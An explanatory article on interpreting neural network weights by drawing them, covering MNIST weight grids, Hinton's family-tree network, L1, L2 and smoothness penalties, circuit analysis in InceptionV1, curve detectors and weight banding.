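# Reading neural network weights by eye, and the penalties that make them readable

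## Weights, how they are drawn, and what a penalty does

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Its weights are adjustable numbers that determine which outputs it produces for a given input. The smallest networks have a few dozen weights, and the largest have a trillion or more. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can print them all, so since the 1980s researchers have tried to find out how a network works by drawing its weights and looking at the drawing.

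Some drawings of weights show a pattern that a person can name at once, while others look like television static even when the network performs well. A penalty, which is an extra term in training that raises the loss for some arrangements of weights, can turn static into shapes that people recognise. It is harder to establish whether a recognisable shape describes the network correctly than to recognise it.

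### A network for handwritten digits

The usual teaching example classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images. In 3Blue1Brown's online mathematics lesson *But what is a Neural Network?*, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network is made of units, each holding one number, called its activation. The units are arranged in layers, with 784 input units (one for each pixel), two hidden layers of 16 units each, and an output layer of 10 units (one for each digit). The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest activation.

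Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and each connection has its own weight. To get the activation of a unit in the first hidden layer, the computer multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight on its connection, adds up the 784 products, adds one more learned number (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function f:

activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₇₈₄a₇₈₄ + b)

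The lesson uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Newer networks tend to use ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network needs a nonlinear function like these because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer. The network has 13,002 adjustable numbers, including its biases, and 12,544 of them are the weights from the pixels to the first hidden layer.

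The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. In 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, the loss for one image is the sum of the squared differences between the ten outputs and their targets, and the loss for the whole network is the average over all training images. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if any one weight grew slightly, and does this for every weight. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out an efficient way to calculate these changes in the loss, working backwards from the output layer.

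The first layer can be drawn because each of the 784 weights into a hidden unit belongs to one pixel. Each weight takes its pixel's place on a 28 × 28 grid, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative. A bright pixel raises the unit's total where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. Suppose we set the weights by hand, with a short horizontal bar of positive weights and zeros elsewhere. The unit then responds to a stroke in that place, but also to any big blob that covers it. If we add negative weights above and below the bar, the unit responds most to a thin bright stroke with dark on either side. Apart from the bias and the activation function, the grid shows everything that determines the unit's response to an input. Among all inputs of a fixed overall size (negative brightness allowed), the one that produces the largest total is proportional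 to the weights.

The trained network in 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* gets about 96% of new digits right, but its sixteen first-layer grids look "almost random", with some loose blobs, rather than like stroke detectors. The same network confidently classifies an image of random noise as a 5. The grids look so rough in good part because training never used the fact that some pixels are neighbours.

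An easy way to get weights that look like digits is to skip training and compare each image with the average image of each digit. Anybody could understand this method by looking at the ten average images, but *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports an accuracy of 82.0% for it, compared with 96.7% for a trained network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

### Images, squares and lines

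Software manuals treat the first-layer picture as a routine check. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example from the popular Python library scikit-learn, trains a network with 40 hidden units to 95.3% accuracy and draws the incoming weights of 16 of them as greyscale images. According to its notes, weights that look unstructured may never have been used, and very large ones may mean that the penalty is too weak or the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is too high. Longer training, also according to the notes, would make the images much smoother. All 16 images share one grey scale, which runs from half the lowest weight to half the highest. Weights outside that range appear fully black or white, which makes differences among the weaker ones easier to see.

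Networks for photographs mostly use convolution, in which a small filter slides across the image and applies the same few weights at every position. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier from 2012. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it can be drawn as a tiny colour picture. The survey draws the second layer in the same way, but the patterns are hard to understand because those weights multiply the outputs of other units rather than pixels. Layers where every unit connects to every other are even harder to read. Their units are in arbitrary order, as Yosinski, Clune and colleagues point out in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), so a unit's position on a grid has no spatial meaning.

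Some inputs have no spatial layout. Neighbouring bytes in an Atari console's memory, for example, may be unrelated, so drawing their weights as a picture would not help. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude examined the weights of networks that play Atari games from these bytes. It identified three of the four games by finding the few bytes with unusually large weights and recalling what those bytes hold in each game.

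Weights without a layout can be drawn as a Hinton diagram, named after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Matplotlib's *Hinton diagrams* describes the convention as a grid of squares, white for positive weights and black for negative, with larger squares for larger magnitudes. The format is compact, but it doesn't show how the units connect. WPI's *Preliminary Research*, a student survey of such drawings, notes that people judge areas less accurately than lengths.

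A connection graph shows how a network is wired by drawing units as circles and weights as lines between them. A line's thickness, its length or a printed number gives the weight's magnitude. Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, proposed a version called the bond diagram, in which a triangle points from each unit towards the unit it connects to, and the triangle's length gives the size of the weight. Their live animations ran well only for networks of up to about 30 weights. Crowding is the persistent problem with connection graphs.

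On a network that small, though, a connection graph can be a complete explanation. Rumelhart and colleagues trained one to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its centre. It has two hidden units and one output unit. The weights from mirror-image inputs to each hidden unit are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row adds up to zero. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. The sizes of the weights are roughly 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, a ratio of 1:2:4. That ratio gives each of the eight half-rows a different sum, like the place values in a binary number, so only the mirror image can cancel it. The two hidden units have the same weights with the signs flipped, so any asymmetrical row turns one of them on, and that unit switches the output off. There are only 64 possible rows, so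 a reader can check all of them by hand.

Wejchert and Tesauro trained a network on the same task and saw the same graded arrangement in their diagram. Which pair of inputs got the largest weights depended on the random starting values.

### Hinton's family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) is the best-known early case of reading meanings off weights. The data are two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Twelve relationships (father, aunt, nephew and so on) yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt X". The network receives a person and a relationship and must switch on the output units for the right person or people. Each person has a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marks anyone as English, old or related to anybody else. The 24 person units feed into 6 hidden units, and the 12 relationship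 units feed into another 6. Both groups of 6 feed into a layer of 12, which is followed by a layer of 6 and then the 24 output units.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, in 1,500 passes, and drew the weights from the 24 people into the 6 hidden units as black and white rectangles. Unit 1 separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. None of the six encodes a person's sex, which the network doesn't need because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). One of the six units on the relationship side only predicts the sex of the answer.

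The twenty-four people have no natural order, and Hinton's drawing puts the English in one row with each Italian directly beneath the matching English person. Most units show two nearly identical rows, so a reader can see at once that they do not distinguish the English from the Italians. If the people were in random order, the weights would be the same but the pattern would be much harder to spot.

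The network's test results also fit this reading of the drawing, though they cover only four facts. Hinton trained the network twice from different random starts and tested it on the four facts left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. For each test fact, the output also showed a slight activation of the matching person in the other family, as one would expect if most of the hidden units do not distinguish the families.

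In the paper, Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update "to make it easier to interpret the weights", an early use of a penalty for this purpose.

### What a penalty adds

Ordinary training minimises the data loss alone, that is, the misfit between outputs and targets. With a penalty, training minimises a sum:

total loss = data loss + λ × penalty

The penalty depends only on the weights. The number λ, the penalty strength, sets how much misfit training will accept in exchange for weights of the preferred kind. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. Three penalties matter most for pictures of weights:

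- Weight decay, or L2: penalty = Σ wᵢ². It discourages large weights, and favours several moderate ones over a single big one.
- The L1 penalty: penalty = Σ |wᵢ|. It discourages every weight that is not zero, and drives many of them to exactly zero.
- The smoothness penalty: penalty = Σ (wᵢ − wⱼ)², summed over pairs of neighbours on the grid. It discourages abrupt changes from one pixel to the next, and costs nothing where neighbours are equal, however large they are.

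L1 and L2 penalties differ in how hard they pull a small weight towards zero. Under L2 the pull is 2λw, which weakens as the weight shrinks, so weights become small without reaching zero. Under L1 the pull is λ whatever the weight's size, so a weight ends at exactly zero whenever the data loss's pull on it at zero is weaker than λ. Fleuret's *L2 and L1 penalties* states this condition for convex (bowl-shaped) losses.

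Fleuret also trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 digits with an L1 penalty of increasing strength. The error on new images was 6.4% with no penalty, 6.8% with about a tenth of the weights at zero, and 51.6% with more than nine tenths at zero. In *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1*, Mensch trained a simpler classifier with no hidden layer. About 75% of its weights were zero, and it classified 82.5% of new digits correctly. Its weights form ten sparse pictures, one for each digit. Mensch describes these as easier to interpret, but the accuracy as well below that of the same classifier with an L2 penalty. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) is an early paper on the smoothness penalty, which it uses to push hidden units towards smoother features.

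Hinton's shrinking by 0.2% is weight decay in another form. After long training, the shrinkage balances the slope of the data loss, and Hinton took each weight's final size as a sign of how useful it is in reducing the error. This is right for small changes, because at the balance point a weight's size is proportional to how steeply the error would fall if the weight grew a little more. But the size does not measure how much worse the network would do without the weight. Hinton also noticed that weight decay sometimes produces pairs of near-identical units. Two units with weights of ½w do the work of one unit with weight w, but incur half the penalty, because (½w)² + (½w)² = ½w². Such a pair in the picture is an effect of the penalty, and the task may have needed only one of the units.

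### Transformers, circuits and ablation

Language models are transformers, and their weights are harder to draw. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through every layer of the network. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it.

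Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP layers, read from the stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much every earlier token should count, mixes information from those tokens in these proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. (People also call the proportions "attention weights", but they change with every text. The learned weights are the matrices that produce them.) An MLP layer works on one token at a time, with hidden units of the same kind as in the digit network. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. Because all components share one vector, a later component can read what any earlier one added. The positions in that vector have no spatial order, and no part of the model is laid out as a pixel grid.

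For this reason, people who study transformers more often draw connection graphs than images. They look for circuits, which are small sets of units and connections said to carry out one task inside the network. The standard test is ablation, in which the researcher removes a weight or unit, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and sees what changes. If a proposed circuit does carry out the task, the network should fail at the task when the circuit is removed but still mostly perform it when everything else is removed.

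### Readable and faithful

Weights are readable if a person can tell from them what a unit responds to. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. The symmetry network's weights are readable, and the explanation read from them is faithful. Few people could read the digit network's weights, though the network works well. The troublesome case is when someone is confident in a reading that is wrong.

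In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) produced several of these mistakes on purpose. The reader was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, but a person could make the same mistakes. Claude received the weights of small image classifiers as plain text and could not run the classifiers. One had learned CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, four of them vehicles and six animals. Claude correctly found that the output weights fall into a group of four and a group of six. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to other output positions. Claude still found the right groups, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order and mislabelled every output it interpreted, calling the airplane output "bird". When shown a network for satellite images, it gave the label "frog" to an output whose favoured feature responds most to trees. Ahmed also scrambled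 the weights until the network did no better than guessing, and Claude still offered CIFAR-10 as its best guess, with 45% confidence.

In a transformer, strong weights can support two different explanations of the same feature, a pattern of activity that researchers treat as a single item of meaning. *Circuit Insights* (2025) identifies the tokens to which each feature has the strongest weights. For one feature, the top tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are close to random and do not match its behaviour. The feature takes its input from another feature two layers earlier, and the weights between the two are also very strong.

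By this standard, Hinton's family-tree readings are still only plausible. His paper reports no ablation, though one would have been easy to run. If unit 2 does encode generation, then with the unit set to its average value, the network should give answers from the wrong generation but the right family.

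## Reading the weights of hidden layers

Hinton could interpret the first weights in the family-tree network because every input unit stood for a known person. A weight between two hidden layers, however, connects one unit of unknown meaning to another. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares such weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program, which move numbers between unnamed registers.

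Hidden layers also have a great many weights. In a convolutional network, each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, and each filter in the next layer takes input from a small patch of all the channels at once. Researchers count a filter as one unit, although it is applied at every position. A first-layer filter has only three input channels, red, green and blue. A later filter that covers 5 × 5 positions in 256 channels has 6,400 weights, and a layer of 400 such filters has more than two and a half million. An important influence on a unit may also come from another unit two layers back, and no single stored weight links the two.

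Voss and colleagues developed their drawing methods on InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that sorts photographs into about a thousand classes. To their knowledge, nobody before them had worked out meaningful algorithms from the weights between hidden layers.

### Three colours for hundreds of channels

The simplest method uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to reduce the input channels to three, so that a filter deep in the network becomes a small colour picture like one from the first layer. NMF approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two much smaller ones.

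Take the filter with 6,400 weights and write them as a table with 25 rows, one for each position in the 5 × 5 patch, and 256 columns, one for each channel. NMF looks for three typical rows and, for every position, three amounts, so that mixing the typical rows in those amounts comes as close as possible to the real row:

weights at position p ≈ r(p) × row₁ + g(p) × row₂ + b(p) × row₃

The amounts r, g and b then set the brightness of red, green and blue at that position in the picture. Ordinary NMF allows no negative numbers, so it can't represent negative weights. The one-sided version restricts only one of the two smaller tables. The amounts are the natural ones to restrict, since a screen can't display a negative quantity of red.

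The weight pictures for ten units in one of InceptionV1's middle layers have tidy spatial shapes, which is a useful check that the units have learned something. Scikit-learn's manual recommends a similar check on first-layer pictures. But a red patch stands for a mixture of 256 unlabeled channels, so a reader can't tell from the shape what the unit responds to.

### Labels for the units

To label a unit, the researchers make an image that activates it, a technique called feature visualisation. It uses gradients, as training does, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels instead. The image starts as random noise, and each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation.

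Olah's slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) give the example of a unit that seems to detect dog heads. The photographs that excite it most all contain dog heads, but they would also excite a detector of snouts or of a certain kind of fur. The synthetic image contains a snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement, which favours the dog-head reading, because nothing enters such an image unless it helps to raise the activation. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) mentions the important caveat that the method tends to produce something close to static without some penalty on rough or unnatural images. So the labels are recognisable partly because of this penalty, or regulariser.

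Once the units have labels, researchers can draw the weights between them. For a chosen unit, they pick the input channels with the largest weights and draw each channel's weights as a small grid, beside the synthetic image for that channel. A row of such grids in the same format is a "small multiple", a standard device in statistical graphics. For two related families of units, such as the curve detectors in neighbouring layers, the grids form a table that shows how the weights change with the units' preferred orientation.

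Another way to draw the weights is to show one image for each position in the filter, combining all the input channels. The weights at each position define a mixture of input units, and feature visualisation can make an image that excites this mixture as strongly as possible. These images are then arranged by position into a mosaic. For a unit that detects cars, the mosaic has windows in the upper part and wheels below. This method fails when one position responds to several unrelated things, since a single image can't show them all.

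NMF also works better with labels. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units in InceptionV1 that react to a change from high spatial frequency (fine detail) to low spatial frequency (smoothness), as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. When Voss and colleagues factorised the incoming weights of six of these units, two factors explained much of the pattern. One factor groups earlier units that respond to fine detail, the other groups earlier units that respond to smooth areas, and the six detectors combine the two in different spatial arrangements. A reader then has to understand two factors and six layouts instead of six filters with hundreds of inputs each.

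Reading hidden-layer weights this way depends on the units being labelled correctly. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Many of the others are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things), so a weight to or from one of them has no single interpretation.

The drawings also leave out most of the weights. Showing only the largest ones is practical, but Voss and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the long tail of small ones. Training a network to have few connections would shorten the tail, though the results might not carry over to ordinary networks. Factorising covers more of the weights at once, but the factors can themselves be polysemantic, and they no longer line up with the units, to which the activation function is applied.

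### Expanded weights and the boundary detectors

For influences that span several layers, Voss and colleagues multiply the weight matrices together. If W₁ holds the weights from layer 1 to layer 2, and W₂ those from layer 2 to layer 3, the expanded weights from layer 1 to layer 3 are:

expanded weights = W₂W₁

Each entry adds up all the routes from one unit to another. A route through a middle unit contributes the product of its two weights, so two positive weights or two negative ones make a positive contribution, and one of each makes a negative one. The calculation ignores the activation function in the middle layer, or replaces it with the closest linear function. (In transformers, researchers call such products virtual weights.)

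Expanding can make a unit simpler to describe. One unit in the layer called mixed3b has its strongest inputs from five units that distinguish black and white from colour. The purpose is not obvious from the five grids, but the expanded weights from one layer further back show that the five units together detect an absence of colour in the centre of the patch. Expanding also helps to skip bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few to save computation, so their units are often polysemantic.

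Over many layers, expanded weights tend to form smooth, rounded shapes that Voss and colleagues compare to drawings of electron orbitals. They do not know how to interpret these shapes. Some of the smoothness may come from the method. Networks like InceptionV1 contain pooling steps that keep only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, and a natural linear substitute for these steps is averaging, which blurs the result.

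The method breaks down where the nonlinearity does the important work, and the paper gives its own example. InceptionV1's boundary detectors respond to a change between fine detail and smoothness in either direction. They get this ability by adding up high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. In a stripped-down version, let L be the amount of fine detail on the left of the patch and R the amount on the right. Two detectors, A and B, feed the boundary unit with weights of 1:

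A = max(0, L − R)

B = max(0, R − L)

boundary unit = A + B

The expanded weight from L to the boundary unit is 1 × 1 through A plus 1 × (−1) through B, which is zero. The expanded weight from R is also zero.

| Detail on left (L) | Detail on right (R) | A | B | Boundary unit | Expanded weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
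| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Detail on the left switches the boundary unit on if the right is smooth and off if the right is detailed too. Both effects are strong, but they cancel in the expanded weights because the linear calculation lets B go negative, whereas in the real network B stops at zero. The same happens in InceptionV1, where a unit that responds to fine detail strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed one boundary detector, but its expanded weights to that boundary detector are close to zero. Anyone who looked only at a drawing of those weights would wrongly conclude that the boundary detector ignores fine detail.

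If the two mirrored hidden units in Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry network have equal negative weights to the output, every expanded weight from an input to the output is zero, even though the output depends on all six inputs.

Voss and colleagues suggest searching for the largest effect that the first unit could have on the second, calculating the effect for one particular image, or collecting the effects over many images and factorising them into typical cases. In the stripped-down version, the effect of L is +1 when there is more detail on the left and −1 when there is more on the right, so any of these methods would reveal it. But they all rely on particular inputs, not on the weights alone. Basic NMF has trouble with the same units, because it puts detectors facing opposite ways into one factor.

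### Curve detectors written by hand

The reading of hidden weights has gone furthest with curve detectors. Ten units in mixed3b respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured these units' responses before explaining their weights. They drew artificial curves of many orientations and radii and recorded how strongly each unit responded to each one. The best drawings raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. As a curve turns away from a unit's preferred orientation, that unit's response weakens and the next unit's response strengthens. But some barely visible changes to a drawing changed the activation by several standard deviations.

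The researchers also studied photographs, concentrating on one of the ten units. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into those with a good curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing another way, or no curve. Almost all the images that strongly activated the unit contained curves. Weak activations were harder to interpret, and they matter a lot because the unit is mostly off or weakly active. Images with good or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. On closer inspection, many of the images labelled as having no curve did contain faint ones.

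In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then explained how the weights produce this behaviour. Small edge filters feed crude line detectors. These feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the ten units in mixed3b. At every stage, a unit has positive weights from line or curve detectors that lie along the tangent of its own shape, much as short straight strokes can sketch an arc. Most units are rotated copies of others in their family, so an explanation of one also covers its copies, which cuts the number of weights to explain about fifty-fold.

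One of the researchers tested this explanation by writing a short program based on it. The program filled in the weights of an empty network by rule, without using the learned values. According to Olah, it covered hundreds of units over five layers. The team then showed artificial curves to both networks. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

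The match between the hand-written and learned units is much better evidence than a persuasive drawing, because someone who misunderstood how the weights detect curves would be unlikely to write units that respond the same way. It supports the explanation for drawings of curves, the inputs on which the two networks agree. The learned units also tolerate changes in colour, brightness and texture, while the hand-written ones are less robust to colour and texture. The explanation therefore covers the geometry but leaves out part of what makes the learned units work on photographs.

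A harder test is to put the hand-written part into the full network and see whether the network still classifies photographs. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* reports that the team spliced it into a model, but does not give the model's accuracy afterwards. A different circuit has been tested by ablation. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing animal heads, and Olah reports that removing the right-facing detector causes the network to misclassify animals that face right.

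The team expected the curve family to take a week but spent months on it. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah said that the largest circuit the team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

The inventory was incomplete even for curves. *Curve Detectors* had reported gaps in the orientations covered by the ten units, and attributed them partly to other units that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) identified further curve detectors in the gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. These detectors are not apparent in any single unit because their activity is spread over several units that also have other functions,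 an effect of superposition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had allowed for such cases by defining a feature as a direction, which may combine many units. But a researcher who draws the weights unit by unit has to know the direction before drawing its weights.

### Stripes in the last layer

Some patterns are visible only across a whole layer. Ludwig Schubert, a member of the same team, found one by accident and took it for a bug. When the filters in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 are drawn in three colours with NMF, nearly all of them consist of horizontal stripes. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) found the same stripes in two other image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

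A striped filter's weights change a lot from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right, so its response depends mostly on how things are arranged vertically. Many networks follow their last convolution with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over all positions. The layer that picks the class therefore receives information about how much of something the image contained, but not where it was. The researchers hypothesize that stripes let the network record vertical arrangement before the averaging destroys it. AlexNet has no such averaging, and the weights of the layer after its convolutions vary strongly with height in the image.

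To test this, Petrov and colleagues built a simplified network that reliably develops stripes and trained altered versions of it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. When they turned every photograph by 90 degrees, the stripes came out vertical. This rules out a numerical fault and shows the direction comes from the photographs, which have a top and a bottom but usually look just as natural in a mirror. When they removed the averaging, the stripes disappeared. The final layer then needed 49 times as many weights, because it received 7 × 7 positions instead of one average, and the network overfitted, learning its training images too closely to do well on new ones.

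A third version averaged only along each row, which preserves height, so under the hypothesis there should be no stripes. They vanished from the last convolutional layer, but the researchers were surprised to find clear ones in the layer before it.

They also retrained the three well-known networks. Rotation turned the stripes in all of them. Removing the pooling step eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling causes the stripes in some networks, but something else must be able to produce them too. The stripes are mostly a consequence of how the designers structured the end of the network, though without the retraining they could have been mistaken for a bug or for a fact about what the last layer detects.

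Petrov and colleagues could not tell whether the stripes are good or bad for a network, and had no design change to recommend. They also thought it unclear whether studying trained networks had yet led to any significant improvement in design. Zeiler and Fergus arguably provide an example. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they examined a copy of AlexNet and found that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that some were "dead", with no visible pattern. When they projected second-layer activations back to pixels, they saw aliasing, the false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too sparsely. They attributed the aliasing to the stride, the distance a filter moves between positions.

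They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the stride from four pixels to two. The new filters were more distinct, fewer were dead, and the aliasing disappeared. The correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 16.5% of validation photographs, down from 18.1%. Looking at the filters during training had also shown them that a few came to dominate the rest, so they scaled down any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from extra computation rather than from fixing the faults they had seen, because halving the stride makes the network apply each first-layer filter at about four times as many positions.

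## How a smoothness penalty changes a picture of weights

The first-layer grids of the digit network looked almost random even though the network worked. The training images explain much of this. Suppose a single unit adds up four weighted pixels, with no activation function, and the pixels always come in matching pairs, so every input has the form (a, a, b, b). The correct output is a + b. The weights (1, 0, 1, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both produce it on every possible training image, but drawn as pictures, the first set is a row of stripes and the second is a plain grey bar. Any other weights also work if the first two add up to 1 and the last two add up to 1.

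The random starting values determine which of these sets training reaches. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. The first two inputs are always equal, so the first two weights change by the same amount and the gap between them stays fixed. If the weights start at (0.4, −0.1, −0.3, 0.2), training adds 0.35 to each of the first two weights and 0.55 to each of the last two, ending at (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). The bright ends and dark centre of the resulting picture come entirely from the random start.

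Pixels that never change have a similar effect. Handwritten digits sit in the middle of the image, so many pixels near the border are black in every image. The weight of such a pixel always multiplies zero, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its starting value. A pixel with some other constant brightness works like a second bias, so its weight can rise while the real bias falls without changing the output.

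Neighbouring pixels in real images are similar rather than identical, which makes the problem only slightly milder. Suppose two pixels vary equally and have a correlation of 0.98. The variance of their sum is then 99 times the variance of their difference (1.98 against 0.02), so gradient descent corrects the sum of the two weights 99 times faster than their difference. By the time 99% of the error in the sum has gone, about 95% of the error in the difference remains, including any that came from the random starting weights. This may be one reason why, according to scikit-learn's notes, longer training should give smoother pictures.

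But longer training can't remove all of the noise. If the training targets contain random errors, the best-fitting weights absorb some of them, which adds 99 times more variance to the gap between the two weights than to their sum. Either way, a bright weight ends up beside a dark one where the ideal weights may have been equal, and over hundreds of pixels the picture looks like static.

### What weight decay removes

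In 1991, Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, worked out what weight decay does to these leftovers. They began with a linear unit and split its weights into two parts. The first part is a combination of training inputs, scaled and added together. The second part is at right angles to every training input, so it adds nothing to the output on any of them. In the four-pixel example the split is:

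(0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75) = (½, ½, ½, ½) + (¼, −¼, −¼, ¼)

The second part gives ¼a − ¼a − ¼b + ¼b, which is always zero.

Without weight decay, the second part stays at its starting value. With weight decay of strength λ, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the training time, because the data loss has no slope in that direction to oppose the shrinking. Even a tiny λ will eventually remove it, leaving the smallest set of weights that fits the data, here the plain grey bar. Hinton's shrinkage of 0.2% per update would reduce the second part to about 5% of its starting size after 1,500 updates. An L1 penalty is the same for the stripes and the bar, since the absolute values add up to 2 in both.

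Krogh and Hertz also showed that the smallest solution is the best one on average. The training data contain no information about the second part of the ideal weights, and if those weights are as likely to deviate in one direction as in the other, zero is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. When the targets contain random errors, weight decay helps in another way, by keeping the unit from fitting the errors. The best penalty strength in that case is:

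λ = σ² / u²

Here σ² is the variance of the errors and u² is the average square of an ideal weight. The formula does not depend on the correlations between the inputs.

For networks with hidden layers, the argument holds only close to a good solution. The sets of weights that fit perfectly form a curved valley, possibly one of several, and Krogh and Hertz could not prove that the smallest weights in the valley are the best. They tested the idea on NetTalk, where a network learns to pronounce written English. Their network had 40 hidden units and about 8,400 weights. They trained it on between 400 and 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on new words. It also lowered the share of wrong speech sounds, but by a smaller proportion. A slightly weaker penalty and a slightly stronger one gave practically the same results.

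### From small weights to smooth ones

Under weight decay, zero is the default for anything the data leave open. For weights that belong to pixels there is often a better default, namely the weights next door. People never write a stroke in exactly the same place twice, so a pixel that helps to detect the stroke probably has neighbours that help too. The smoothness penalty puts this assumption into the loss. For a line of three pixels it is:

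penalty = (w₁ − w₂)² + (w₂ − w₃)² = w₁² + 2w₂² + w₃² − 2w₁w₂ − 2w₂w₃

Mathematicians write this penalty as wᵀΔw, where w is the list of weights and Δ is a matrix, or table of numbers, called the grid Laplacian. For three pixels its rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Each number on the diagonal is how many neighbours a pixel has, and each −1 marks a pair of neighbours. The same rule applies to a two-dimensional image, where a pixel away from the edge has four neighbours. Stanford's *Penalized discriminants*, a set of statistics lecture notes, builds Δ from a matrix D that turns the weights into a list of differences, one for each pair of neighbours. Δ is DᵀD, so the penalty equals the sum of the squared differences.

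The gradient of the penalty is 2Δw. For a pixel with n neighbours it works out as:

2n × (the pixel's weight − the average weight of its neighbours)

A step of gradient descent on the smoothness penalty moves each weight towards the average of its neighbours, while a step of weight decay moves it towards zero.

Weight decay and the smoothness penalty can produce quite different pictures where the data don't constrain the weights. Suppose the middle of three pixels is black in every training image and the two outer weights are fixed at 1. With no penalty, the middle weight w keeps its random starting value. Weight decay adds w² to the loss, which sets w to 0. The smoothness penalty adds (1 − w)² + (w − 1)², which sets w to 1. With both penalties at equal strength, w would be ⅔. The network fits the data equally well in every case, but the smoothness penalty alone produces an unbroken bar,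 even though the data provide no evidence for its middle weight.

In a digit network, the same thing happens in the blank margin of the image. The penalty spreads the weights of the outermost useful pixels towards the edge, so the unit seems to have learned something about ink in the margin. The unit would respond to ink there, but no training image had any, so that response was never tested. Whoever draws the picture can guard against this misreading by leaving blank every pixel that never varies in the training images.

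The penalty can also invent a gradient between pixels that the data can't tell apart. Go back to inputs of the form (a, a, b, b), but let the right output be a − b. Weight decay leads to (½, ½, −½, −½), which treats the pixels in each pair alike. The smoothness penalty leads to (⅔, ⅓, −⅓, −⅔), because making the large drop in the middle smaller saves more than the two new slopes cost. Someone reading this picture would conclude that the outer pixel of each pair matters twice as much as its twin. (Correlated inputs can make weights misleading even without a penalty.)

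Statisticians express the assumption behind the penalty as a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. If the targets contain normally distributed errors with variance σ², minimising the squared errors plus λwᵀΔw gives the most probable weights under a prior proportional to:

exp(−λwᵀΔw / 2σ²)

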